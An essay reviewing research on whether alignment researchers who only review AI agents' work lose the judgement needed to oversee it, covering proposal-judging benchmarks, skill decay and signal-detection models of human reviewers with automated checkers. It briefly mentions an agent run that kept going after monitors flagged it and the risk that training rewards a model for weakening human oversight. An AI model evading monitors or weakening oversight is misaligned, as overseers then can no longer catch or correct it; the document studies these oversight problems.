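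Bowkis and colleagues instead attribute the success of science to having time to discover mistakes. Scientists have often judged badly. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, for which they had no good evidence. Physics recovered because people kept testing ideas and building on them, and the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to give up the aether. Alignment researchers may not have enough time for this, because a developer that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous model before anybody finds the error.

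The disagreement is therefore largely about whether errors are found before anyone relies on the result. In research on existing models, they often are. If a method for reducing sycophancy in a small model doesn't work, another team can find out next month and no harm follows. The August study used a hidden benchmark that could reveal methods that worked only on the questions the agents had seen. Carlsmith seems right about this kind of work, which makes up much of what agents do now.

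Bowkis and colleagues have the better argument about the final step, from tests on today's models to a prediction about a more capable one. An error in this step may come to light only after release. Calling the research empirical does not help much, because the hard part is deciding what the experiments imply. Carlsmith acknowledges that errors in other sciences may have lower stakes, and his optimism depends on people evaluating the research well enough. He imagines a fully automated research process in which people evaluate the work as it appears and intervene only if they find a problem. That is almost exactly the job that Bainbridge called impossible, although a reviewer would have more time than her operators did.

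### Whether models can judge research proposals

If people can't check agents' judgement, other models might be able to. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge which of two AI safety proposals is better. There is no answer key for this, so they used researchers' opinions instead.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

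Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement rose, to 68%, only for judgements made after discussion in which the researcher reported strong confidence. In the recorded discussions, the most common source of disagreement was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

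Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the clearest cases, the 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of the labels.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the luckiest of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60%. Fable 5's result is probably not all luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and it improved similarly on a second version of the task. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although their instructions included the researchers'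 guidance not to focus on that.

Could the models be right and the experts wrong? A benchmark based on expert opinion would mark down a model whose judgement was better than the experts'. This can explain only part of the result. If two researchers are equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, then

agreement = accuracy² + (1 − accuracy)²

If the experts' errors were independent, 77% agreement would mean that each expert is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match the labels about 87% of the time, far above any model's score. The models' low scores could reflect better judgement than the experts' only if the experts agreed mostly because they shared prejudices. Nobody has tested this by carrying out the 92 pairs of proposals.

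Both the researchers and Fable 5 might also do better with more time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 used little text to reason and couldn't search the web. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels also come from human reviewers' scores, so it can't show whether a model judges better than people.

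Other studies disagree about which part of research judgement is hardest for models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the reverse when it compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers later published. The models could take up the tasks and methods that a research community was working on, but they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches the community later pursued. Experts who didn't know which were AI-written rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. This fits the worry that agents' work can look better than it is, but it also shows that the presentation didn't entirely mislead the experts.

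For now, neither people nor models can reliably judge which safety research is worth doing. A model asked to choose between proposals from a developer's agents would agree with expert opinion only slightly more often than a coin toss would. If the developer instead asked a single expert to choose after a few minutes' reading, a second expert would disagree almost half the time.

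## Whether alignment researchers who only review lose the judgement they need

The ten safety researchers who disagreed so often about proposals had at least done safety research themselves. If AI companies carry out their plans, the people who judge alignment research a few years from now may not have done any for a long time, and some may never have done it. Bainbridge's argument from lost practice suggests that they will judge it worse. Applied to reviewers, the argument runs like this:

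1. Reviewers have to judge agents' research, and sometimes redo or redirect it.
2. Researchers form this judgement, and keep it, by doing research.
3. Once agents do the research, reviewers stop doing it.
4. Therefore experienced reviewers' judgement declines, and newcomers never acquire it.
5. AI developers still depend on human judgement during this time.
6. Therefore reviewers become less able to judge research while developers still rely on them to do so.

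Reviewers have to judge research, but people disagree about whether judgement comes from doing research, how much of this work agents have taken over, and whether human judgement will matter for much longer.

### What taking over means in research

A pilot takes over by flying the aircraft, but a reviewer can take over in several ways. She can rerun an experiment, which mostly takes computer time. She can reject a line of work, for example by telling twenty agents to stop refining a test that she thinks measures the wrong thing. That takes one sentence, but she has to trust her view enough to discard their results. Or she can resume the project by hand, which means reading the agents' code, working out why they made each choice, and making the next choices herself.

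Resuming work by hand may soon be realistic only for small projects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. If OpenAI's researchers stopped trusting their agents, they could not do all that work themselves and would have to abandon most of it.

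A reviewer usually has far more time than a pilot, except when the agent itself misbehaves. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The pace of that incident is closer to that of a control room. Stopping a run takes little research judgement, though, and Bainbridge's advice to automate the shutdown of processes that can be stopped with little loss applies here.

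Having time for each decision also doesn't help much if there are too many decisions. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. At that rate, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to read through. These readers are looking for misbehaviour, not bad science, but people who check the science also have too much work to review.

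Giving the reviewer a week for one project solves most of the problems that come from time pressure, but it doesn't help if nothing in the report strikes her as odd, because she will then approve the work on Monday and spend the rest of the week on something else. Flawed research often comes with no warning like the tone a pilot hears when the autopilot disconnects, so she has to rely on her own judgement to notice that something is wrong. The pipeline operators in Michigan also had plenty of time, but they never came to doubt their explanation.

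Having more time to decide therefore makes lost situation awareness and slow technique much less serious for a reviewer than for a pilot, but it does little to help a reviewer who no longer knows what to be suspicious of.

### Whether judgement comes from doing the work

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) applies Bainbridge's ideas to people who use AI to write and program. It argues that they shift from producing work to evaluating it, which is harder than it sounds. In one experiment it reviews, programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, failed to complete their tasks more often than programmers who used ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they succeeded. Some Copilot users said they had no intuition about where a bug might be, because they hadn't written the code. In another study, programmers who received many suggestions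 at once skimmed them for familiar keywords and structures.

These studies show that people understand work less well when they didn't make it, but not that years of evaluating damage a person's judgement in general. The programmers lacked situation awareness, which more time with the code might have restored, and the AI assistants they used were far weaker than today's agents. Simkute and colleagues also note that the shift from production to evaluation is only partial, since writing a prompt is a kind of production.

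There is still good reason to expect that doing research teaches judgement. Suppose a researcher spent a month on an impressive result, then found that the test questions had leaked into the training data. From then on, she will think of leaks whenever a score jumps. Someone who has only read about leaks knows that they happen but may not think of them at the right moment. Similarly, in Kessel and Wickens's much simpler task, people who had controlled a system were later better at noticing its faults.

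This researcher learned by finding out that she had been wrong. Typing the code herself may have contributed little. If so, a reviewer could keep her judgement by predicting how experiments will turn out and then checking her predictions, even if agents run all the experiments.

Many heads of university laboratories stop running experiments in mid-career and go on judging their students' work for decades, apparently well, which seems to support this view. But they ran experiments for years first, they still choose the questions, and their students tell them what went wrong. Experienced alignment researchers who keep these advantages may lose little judgement by becoming reviewers, but this example is not evidence that people who have never run an experiment would judge well.

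Scientists in other fields disagree about how AI is affecting their judgement. 母 (2026) collected several of their views in *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* (roughly, "With AI, will people's research ability degenerate?"), for the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Luo Tao, who studies concrete dams, said many of his students now ask a language model for a research topic before proposing one. The suggestions look impressive at first, but most recombine existing work. In his experience, good questions come from noticing something wrong on site, such as a crack where there shouldn't be one.

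Chen Xiaole, a pharmacologist, thinks that AI improves researchers' abilities by freeing them from drudgery. He mentions a team that used AI to help choose 20 of 96 candidate molecules to test, which spared it the slow work of purifying and testing them all. Ye Tao, an engineer, expects researchers to split into two groups. Those who let AI choose the problem, write the code and interpret the results may gradually lose the ability to work independently, while those who set the problem themselves and ask AI to attack their conclusions may think more deeply than before. These are opinions, not measurements, but Ye's prediction fits the randomised trial in which programmers who asked an AI only conceptual questions learned about as much as programmers who had no AI.

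### What AI companies' own staff report

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* is the most detailed account from inside an AI company. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used the company's model, Claude, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so most were still doing more than reviewing.

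Some Claude users said they were losing skills or no longer picking up knowledge by accident. Someone who looks for a bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the bug, so its user doesn't learn this.

Anthropic calls the resulting problem the "paradox of supervision". People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but those skills may fade if they rely on it too much. One employee said they worried less about losing the skills themselves than about being unable to oversee AI safely without them. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a clever but dangerous solution, as a talented junior engineer might, and that only someone with experience would have recognised the danger.

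Other staff disagreed. One said that testing ideas more quickly had helped them learn faster in some areas. Another said they had lost skills but weren't worried, because "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". A third said they had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. One senior engineer's view fell between the two. They mostly used Claude where they already knew what a good answer looked like, having learned this "the hard way", and said they would have worried more at the start of their career.

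This study has several limitations. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from people who answered a post on the company's internal chat and 64 from the 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to reply. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part, and because the survey was not anonymous, they may have been reluctant to criticise their employer's product. The researchers did not test anybody's skills, and they asked mainly about programming. An alignment researcher could become a worse programmer but still be a good judge of experiments.

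METR (2026) raised similar concerns about a different survey of Anthropic's staff, which asked about their use of a newer model. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get accurate answers to such questions. Self-reports may be even less reliable for lost skill, since people who are out of practice may not know it. The airline pilots in Gillen's study rated their flying as better than it was.

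Later evidence leaves little doubt that agents now do much of what these people used to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Pistillo and colleagues. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task after a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

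Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a person can meet this description of a supervisor without understanding the work. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. One researcher's impression is weak evidence about his colleagues, but he mentions both ability and will, and the difference matters. If researchers have mainly lost the will to read code, a change of policy could quickly get them reading it again.

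People still do more than approve agents' work. OpenAI found that, in the first half of 2026, someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a very small share of its agents' output. Researchers have therefore stopped doing much of the programming and some of the experimental work themselves, but they still do nearly all of the work of deciding what to study.

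### What nobody has measured

As of December 2026, no study seems to have measured whether alignment researchers lose skill when they stop doing research and only review it. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the literature on AI safety and alignment rarely addresses loss of skill in anyone.

AI companies also publish little about how well their human reviewers perform. Apollo Research has planted failures in the records of agents' work to find out what the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who come after those monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Bodkin and colleagues found that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automated research measure whether staff understand the research. The closest figure is how often people intervene,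 but a person can intervene because they understand the code or just because it crashed.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a suitable test, which is to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs, without telling them, and count how many of the flaws they catch. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to find subtle ones. But the author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form and is no longer seriously pursuing it.

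Even a successful test of this kind would show only how good reviewers are on one day. To find out whether reviewing makes them worse, someone would have to test the same people at least twice, without AI help, and compare them with colleagues who still do research:

effect of only reviewing = (reviewers' later score − their earlier score) − (researchers' later score − their earlier score)

Suppose both groups catch 70% of planted flaws at first. A year later, the reviewers catch 65% and the researchers, who have learned about new kinds of flaw, catch 80%. The reviewers' score has fallen by only 5 points, but it is probably 15 points lower than if they had kept doing research. This assumes the groups were otherwise alike, which is doubtful if people choose whether to review.

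Planted flaws would work well for testing whether reviewers can catch errors in code and experimental design. They would be much less useful for testing whether someone can choose a good research question, because there are no known right answers to score against. Choosing research questions is the hardest part of the judgement to measure, and companies are keeping that part for humans.

### Whether the judgement is becoming obsolete

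Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one. Few programmers need it now, because software called a compiler produces those instructions from code that is easier to read. One of the Anthropic employees argued that worrying about getting rusty only makes sense if programming will some day return to how it was before AI, which they did not expect. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some observers likewise see AI research tools as the latest in a series of conveniences.

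The history of such tools is fairly encouraging. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They consider it an open question whether generative AI will be different. It might be, because an AI system can put together the whole argument as well as do the arithmetic.

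Some research skills are probably obsolete, such as making charts and remembering a programming library's commands. But programmers stopped checking compilers' output because it is almost always correct. Reviewers have jobs only because nobody can say this about agents' research, so their judgement is not obsolete as long as their review is needed.

People still seem to have better judgement than models on the questions that matter most, although the gap is closing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of agents use narrow tasks with results that are easy to check, while real research often requires people to backtrack or try something unconventional. Chen and colleagues note that the benchmarks their agents worked on need to be selected again for each model, because tasks become too easy as models improve. So even in the study where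 agents beat human ideas on every failure tested, the human contribution had to be ongoing.

Anthropic has tried to measure the gap between models' judgement and its researchers'. The researchers found 129 moments in their own work when someone had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the eventual outcome of the work, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comparison favours the models, since it includes only moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic interprets the trend as an early sign that judgement may be another ability that models lack at first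 and later acquire.

A bolder version of the objection is that well-aligned models will not need much human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. They add that declining judgement could make models worse, because training may reward a model for weakening human oversight if the people who rate its output no longer notice it doing so.

### Whether lost judgement would come back

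Research on skill decay gives some support to the employee who expected lost skills to return, because it has found that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. If a company discovered that its agents' work was unsound, its experienced researchers could probably recover most of their lost skill by doing experiments for a few months.

But somebody has to notice that a researcher's skill has faded before she knows to practise it. A researcher who has become a poor judge of experiments approves bad work without feeling that anything is wrong, so she may never learn that she needs practice, whereas she would notice that she can't debug a program as soon as she tried. The objection also assumes that she once had the skill, so it doesn't apply to newcomers.

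A more optimistic objection is that agents will make people better judges. Suppose a researcher who used to run ten experiments a year can now have agents run 200. If she predicts each result and then checks it, she gets 20 times as much practice at predicting results. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that developers should make something like this an explicit goal, by building AI that does research with people and improves their abilities as well as its own. It argues that this would probably be both faster and safer than building AI that improves itself alone.

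This could well be true of experiments with quick, clear results, and it may be the best reason to doubt that reviewing must damage judgement. But it depends on the researcher making her own predictions. If an agent also chooses the experiments, interprets the results and sends her a summary of all 200, she reads about more experiments without getting any more practice than before. Companies in a hurry have little reason to make her predict the results before she sees them.

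Running more experiments also gives researchers no practice at judging whether a method will work on a more capable model that nobody has built yet. Safety assessments depend on that judgement, and researchers have never had much feedback on it, with or without agents.

### How long human judgement has to last

If AI is about to take over the judging as well, human judgement may not have time to decline. Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, suggest how long human judgement might be needed, though they have changed a good deal within a year. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The group's next update brought its forecasts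 forward only slightly.

In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its timelines. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues, who wrote the update, all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, human researchers may need to keep their judgement for only another year or so.

This objection is serious because a year is probably too short for an experienced researcher to lose much judgement, especially if she still chooses research questions. Most newcomers wouldn't have become good judges in a year anyway, so missing the chance would matter less. Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators applies only if there will be later generations of reviewers.

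The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, but a developer also has to decide whether to trust the AI. A system that can do a researcher's job might still be misaligned, and people would have to judge the evidence about that before handing the job over. They would then be making the most important decision after their skills had been fading for the whole period. Someone who had only recently learned to evaluate experiments could lose a good deal of skill even in a year.

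The date could also be wrong, and a company that lets human judgement decline because it expects not to need it will be in trouble if the date slips, or if governments or companies agree to slow down. Many people want a slowdown so that safety research can catch up, but it would also extend how long human reviewers have to stay competent.

### Where new judges would come from

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a note from March 2026, David Africa argues that human judgement will become more valuable for a while, not less. He divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

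| Kind of work | Example | What he expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Slower, and it depends on the field |
| Making a vague concern precise | Defining deception well enough to test for it | AI perhaps doubles people's output, but does not replace their judgement within 18 months |
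| Judging which directions matter | Setting a research agenda | Probably the last to be automated |

He thinks the third kind of work holds up most research agendas. For three of the five agendas he considered, the researchers explicitly said they had not yet found the right precise questions.

His economic argument is that good research direction becomes more valuable as research becomes cheaper to carry out. Suppose an experienced researcher picks a useful experiment 20% of the time and an average one 10% of the time. If each runs ten experiments a year, the experienced researcher gets one more useful result. If agents let each run 1,000, the difference is 100. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying for people whose main job is to implement others' ideas, and invest heavily in researchers with good taste.

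This is sensible advice for the next year or two, and he acknowledges that AI might be able to achieve taste by searching through possibilities. But he does not discuss how anyone would acquire taste after the implementation jobs are gone. Today's senior researchers mostly learned theirs by running experiments, often other people's, and finding out which ones had been a waste of time. If funders follow his advice, they will depend on judgement that came from jobs they no longer pay for. Bainbridge's automated plants were "riding on" their operators' manual experience in the same way.

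Newcomers may also talk less with the people they could learn from. In the Anthropic study, one employee said that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but acknowledged that Claude answered their questions better and that they learned faster. At OpenAI, researchers post fewer requests in one of the main technical help channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI presents this as a sign that agents have removed a bottleneck, and they probably have. But when a junior researcher asks a colleague why a training run crashed, the colleague may also tell them that the experiment wasn't worth running.

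Companies might also employ fewer researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that this could leave less human labour for oversight, and that the remaining researchers could lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors. With fewer junior posts, companies would also have fewer candidates to become the next senior reviewers.

Newcomers could instead learn by directing agents from the start, choosing small questions and finding out within hours whether they had chosen well. This might work better than a traditional apprenticeship, in which a junior researcher could spend a year on one bad idea. Nobody has yet followed researchers trained this way for long enough to know.

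## How better automated checking can leave a weaker human fallback

AI can also check research, so reviewers may not have to rely on their own judgement. A checker is an automated tool that looks for errors in work that people also check, and the best ones are already good. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Quality varies a lot, though. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used papers on astrophysics and machine learning, the best system caught over 80% of the planted errors in one broad category, while two others caught under 3% of all the errors.

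People working alone often do poorly at this. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which hundreds of reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, read papers with nine major planted errors. They found about three on average. The numbers are not directly comparable with Litvak's because the papers and errors differed. Still, a company with a good checker might reasonably question paying to keep its reviewers in practice.

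The automated checker may fail because the service goes down or because the agents move into a kind of research that it handles badly. The company then depends on its reserve, which is people's ability to detect errors unaided. Bainbridge warned that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training human operators. Gan and Gan present a mathematical model of a version of this warning, in which a better checker leads even a careful organisation to keep a smaller reserve.

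### Measuring how well people detect errors

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 analyses, 100 of which contain an error. She flags 80 of the flawed ones, a hit rate of 80%, and 10 of the sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both rates matter, because a reviewer who flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate without telling flawed analyses from sound ones.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each analysis looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and that she flags those above some threshold. Flawed analyses look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look odd and some flawed ones look fine, so the two groups overlap. Her ability to tell them apart is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. This is called d′ ("d-prime"):

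d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. For this reviewer, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12, compared with 0 for someone who guessed.

If she lowered her threshold until she flagged 20% of the sound analyses, she would catch 90% of the flawed ones. Her d′ would still be 2.12, because she would be catching more errors only by raising more false alarms.

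### How skill and a checker add up

Gan and Gan divide the evidence about an error into three parts. The baseline is what people can detect without special training, skill is what training and practice add, and the checker supplies the rest. If the three are independent, they add up in the square of d′:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The square comes from how independent evidence averages out noise. The average of four equally good thermometer readings has half as much random error as one reading. That doubles d′ and quadruples d′², so each reading adds the same amount to d′².

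In Gan and Gan's middle example, the baseline is 0.25, skill is 2.46 and the checker contributes 6.25. Reviewers flag 5% of sound work, and z(5%) is −1.645. While the checker works:

d′² = 0.25 + 2.46 + 6.25 = 8.96, so d′ = 2.993

z(hit rate) = 2.993 − 1.645 = 1.348, so the hit rate is 91.1%

When the checker fails, its 6.25 disappears:

d′² = 0.25 + 2.46 = 2.71, so d′ = 1.646

z(hit rate) = 1.646 − 1.645 ≈ 0, so the hit rate is 50.0%

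Gan and Gan compare this organisation with two others that differ only in how good their checkers are. Each has had a working checker for a long time before it fails:

| Checker | What it adds to d′² | Skill the organisation keeps | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
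| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker goes from missing fewer than one error in 100 to missing almost four in five. Its reviewers are not much better than people with no special training, who would catch 12.6%. The organisation starts retraining at once and nearly catches up with the others after ten periods, but it makes many decisions in the meantime.

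Gan and Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real organisation. A period also has no fixed length. The numbers therefore show that the reversal can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how large it would be at an AI company.

### Why a careful organisation lets skill fall

Each organisation in the table knows that unused skill fades, and it bears the full cost of every error it misses. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises the combined cost of preparation and missed errors.

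Skill falls because it helps reviewers catch fewer additional errors when the checker is good. Suppose reviewers with a skill of 2.46 could gain one more unit through training. By the arithmetic above, they would catch about seven more errors in every 100 with the weakest checker, about two more in every 100 with the middle one, and about one more in every 1,000 with the strongest.

The same unit would catch 11 more errors in every 100 if there were no checker. But the organisation gets that benefit only during a failure, and in this example a working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period. Practice takes extra time in every period because people do by hand what a machine would do faster. With the strongest checker, the organisation gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training.

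This choice is defensible when judged by long-run results. The organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of all errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during failures, missing 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. AI developers may be closer to this case, since much of the harm from releasing a dangerous model would fall on other people.

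### When people matter only if the AI fails

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, also treat skill as an investment, but in their model a firm's AI does the work better than its workers, who take over when it fails. If the firm leaves everything to the AI while it works, then

expected output = (chance the AI works × the AI's output) + (chance it fails × the worker's skill)

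A more capable AI raises its own output, but the value of the worker's skill depends only on how often the AI fails. A single firm whose workers can't leave would therefore invest less in their skill if it expected the AI to fail less often, but not if it expected only the AI's output to rise.

In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, reviewers' skill falls when the checker improves, even if it fails just as often. The reviewers examine the same work as the checker, so its improvement makes their daily contribution less valuable. This model seems to better describe someone who reviews a paper with an AI tool's comments beside it. Singh and colleagues' model better fits an engineer who hears about a project only when the agents get stuck.

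Their model does contain a version of Bainbridge's irony. In it, workers lose skill when the AI does the work and gain skill by staying involved, partly because they get practice when the AI fails. At the learning and forgetting rates in one example, workers have to stay involved in 57% of the work to keep their skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 86% if it fails only 10% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore makes skill more expensive for the firm to maintain and gives it less reason to do so.

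Competition for workers can change this. If two firms pay the same wages, workers prefer the one where they will learn more. A more capable AI can then lead firms to keep people more involved, mainly those already close to the AI's level. Singh and colleagues report that their main results also held in simulations where firms could offer bonuses. Researchers who care about their future careers might therefore push AI companies to preserve some of the skills that other employers value, but these may not include the ability to find errors in safety research.

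### When skill and a checker do not simply add up

People combine their own judgement with a machine's less well than Gan and Gan's formula assumes. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Participants had a d′ of about 2 working alone, and the automated aid had a d′ of 3. The formula gives a combined d′ of √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, but participants with the aid reached only about 2.5, which is lower than if they had accepted the aid's answer every time.

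*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 127 people, whose performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable. The 99.3% in Gan and Gan's example is therefore probably too high for real reviewers using a checker that reliable.

These experiments found people using an aid too little. If reviewers do the same, their skill still matters a good deal while the checker works, and the organisation has more reason to maintain that skill than the model implies. Automation bias, which the model leaves out, would have the opposite effect. A reviewer who accepts whatever the checker reports adds nothing, however skilled she is, so her employer would gain even less from training her. Both problems can affect the same person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts gave an AI's predictions too little weight, but also put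 in less effort when the AI was confident.

Some evidence suggests that skill and an automated checker can substitute for each other. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an automated aid helped novices detect more but made no clear difference to certified screeners, though this difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

A reviewer's skill can also make an automated checker more useful. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), an AI tool wrongly flagged a numerical error in a paper. The reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure, and the tool withdrew the objection. A less skilled reviewer might have reported the supposed error.

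Under the formula, a slightly better checker can make an extra unit of skill more valuable, but only when reviewers must raise very few false alarms and have little evidence to go on. Suppose they may flag only 1% of sound work. Raising d′² from 0.25 to 1.25 increases the share of errors they catch from about 3% to 11%, a gain of 8 points. The next unit increases it to about 20%, a gain of 9, so a unit of skill adds more if the checker has already raised d′². Gan and Gan show that this can't happen if the permitted false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, or if the checker and the baseline would catch at least half of the errors without skilled help. Their warning therefore applies mainly to good checkers, which are the ones a company is most likely to depend on.

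### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

If a company accepts that its reviewers' skill will fade and plans to retrain them if the checker fails, the reviewers will have to rely on whatever skill they have left until the training works.

Suppose they need a skill of 1 to meet the company's standard, and 90% of their skill survives from one period to the next. The checker fails today, and training that starts today takes effect in four periods. The reviewers have to make decisions now and in each of the next three periods. If they start with a skill of exactly 1, they are good enough today, but then fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To be good enough for the last of these decisions, they need

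starting skill × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≥ 1

starting skill ≥ 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

So the company needs 37% more skill than its standard seems to require, and it needs that before anything has gone wrong. More generally,

starting skill = required skill / (survival rate)^(periods until training works − 1)

If training took 12 periods instead of four, the starting skill would have to be about 3.19. A lower starting skill would be enough if newly trained people were already due to arrive, if the checker came back sooner, or if working without it kept the reviewers in practice.

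The rule also assumes that training works, which it may not. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes earlier attempts to train reviewers for scientific journals. Written feedback and workshops did not improve their reviews. A self-study course at another journal made reviewers slightly better at finding errors, but the gain had disappeared after six months. A company that plans to retrain its reviewers in an emergency should know beforehand that its training works and how long it takes.

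If a decision can wait until the checker is working again, the company may not need much of a human reserve. Waiting is harder when agents are producing results every hour, or when the company has to decide whether to release a model just as a competitor is about to release its own.

### Setting a minimum standard

A company could set a minimum standard for its human fallback, such as catching at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker is down, instead of minimising its expected costs. The two aims can require different amounts of skill, even if the company counts all the harm, because the standard stays the same however little an unlikely failure adds to expected costs.

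Gan and Gan calculate what this minimum would cost three organisations that start with the same skill but use different checkers. It adds nothing with the weakest or middle checker, because those organisations would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest, it adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701 per period, or about 15%. The total, 0.807, is still well below the 1.203 for the middle checker. So in this example, a company that moves from the middle checker to the strongest could spend part of its savings on keeping people in practice and still have lower costs than before.

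A minimum has another advantage for AI companies. To minimise expected costs, a company has to know how often its checker will fail and for how long, and it has little evidence about either when the checker is new.

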